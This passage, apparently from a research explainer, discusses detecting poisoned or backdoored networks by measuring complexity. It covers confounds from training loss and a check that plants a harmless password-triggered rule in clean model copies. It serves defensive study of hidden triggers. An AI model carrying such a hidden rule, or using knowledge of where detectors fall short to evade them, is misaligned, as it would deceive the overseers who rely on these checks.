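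In Scherlis and Belrose's experiment, the poisoned network initially had a larger volume because it was learning more slowly. Comparing networks at the same training loss would reduce this problem, but they may need different amounts of training to reach that loss, which can itself change the measured complexity. It is therefore safer to compare them at many checkpoints and plot complexity against loss as well as training steps.

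These controls help with false alarms but don't show whether the method would detect a real hidden rule. To test that, the evaluator can take copies of a clean model and plant a harmless rule in them, such as answering in French after an unusual password. The rule should be about as complex and as rarely active as the suspected behaviour. If the readings for these copies stay within the normal range for clean models, a normal reading for the suspected model is no evidence that it is clean.
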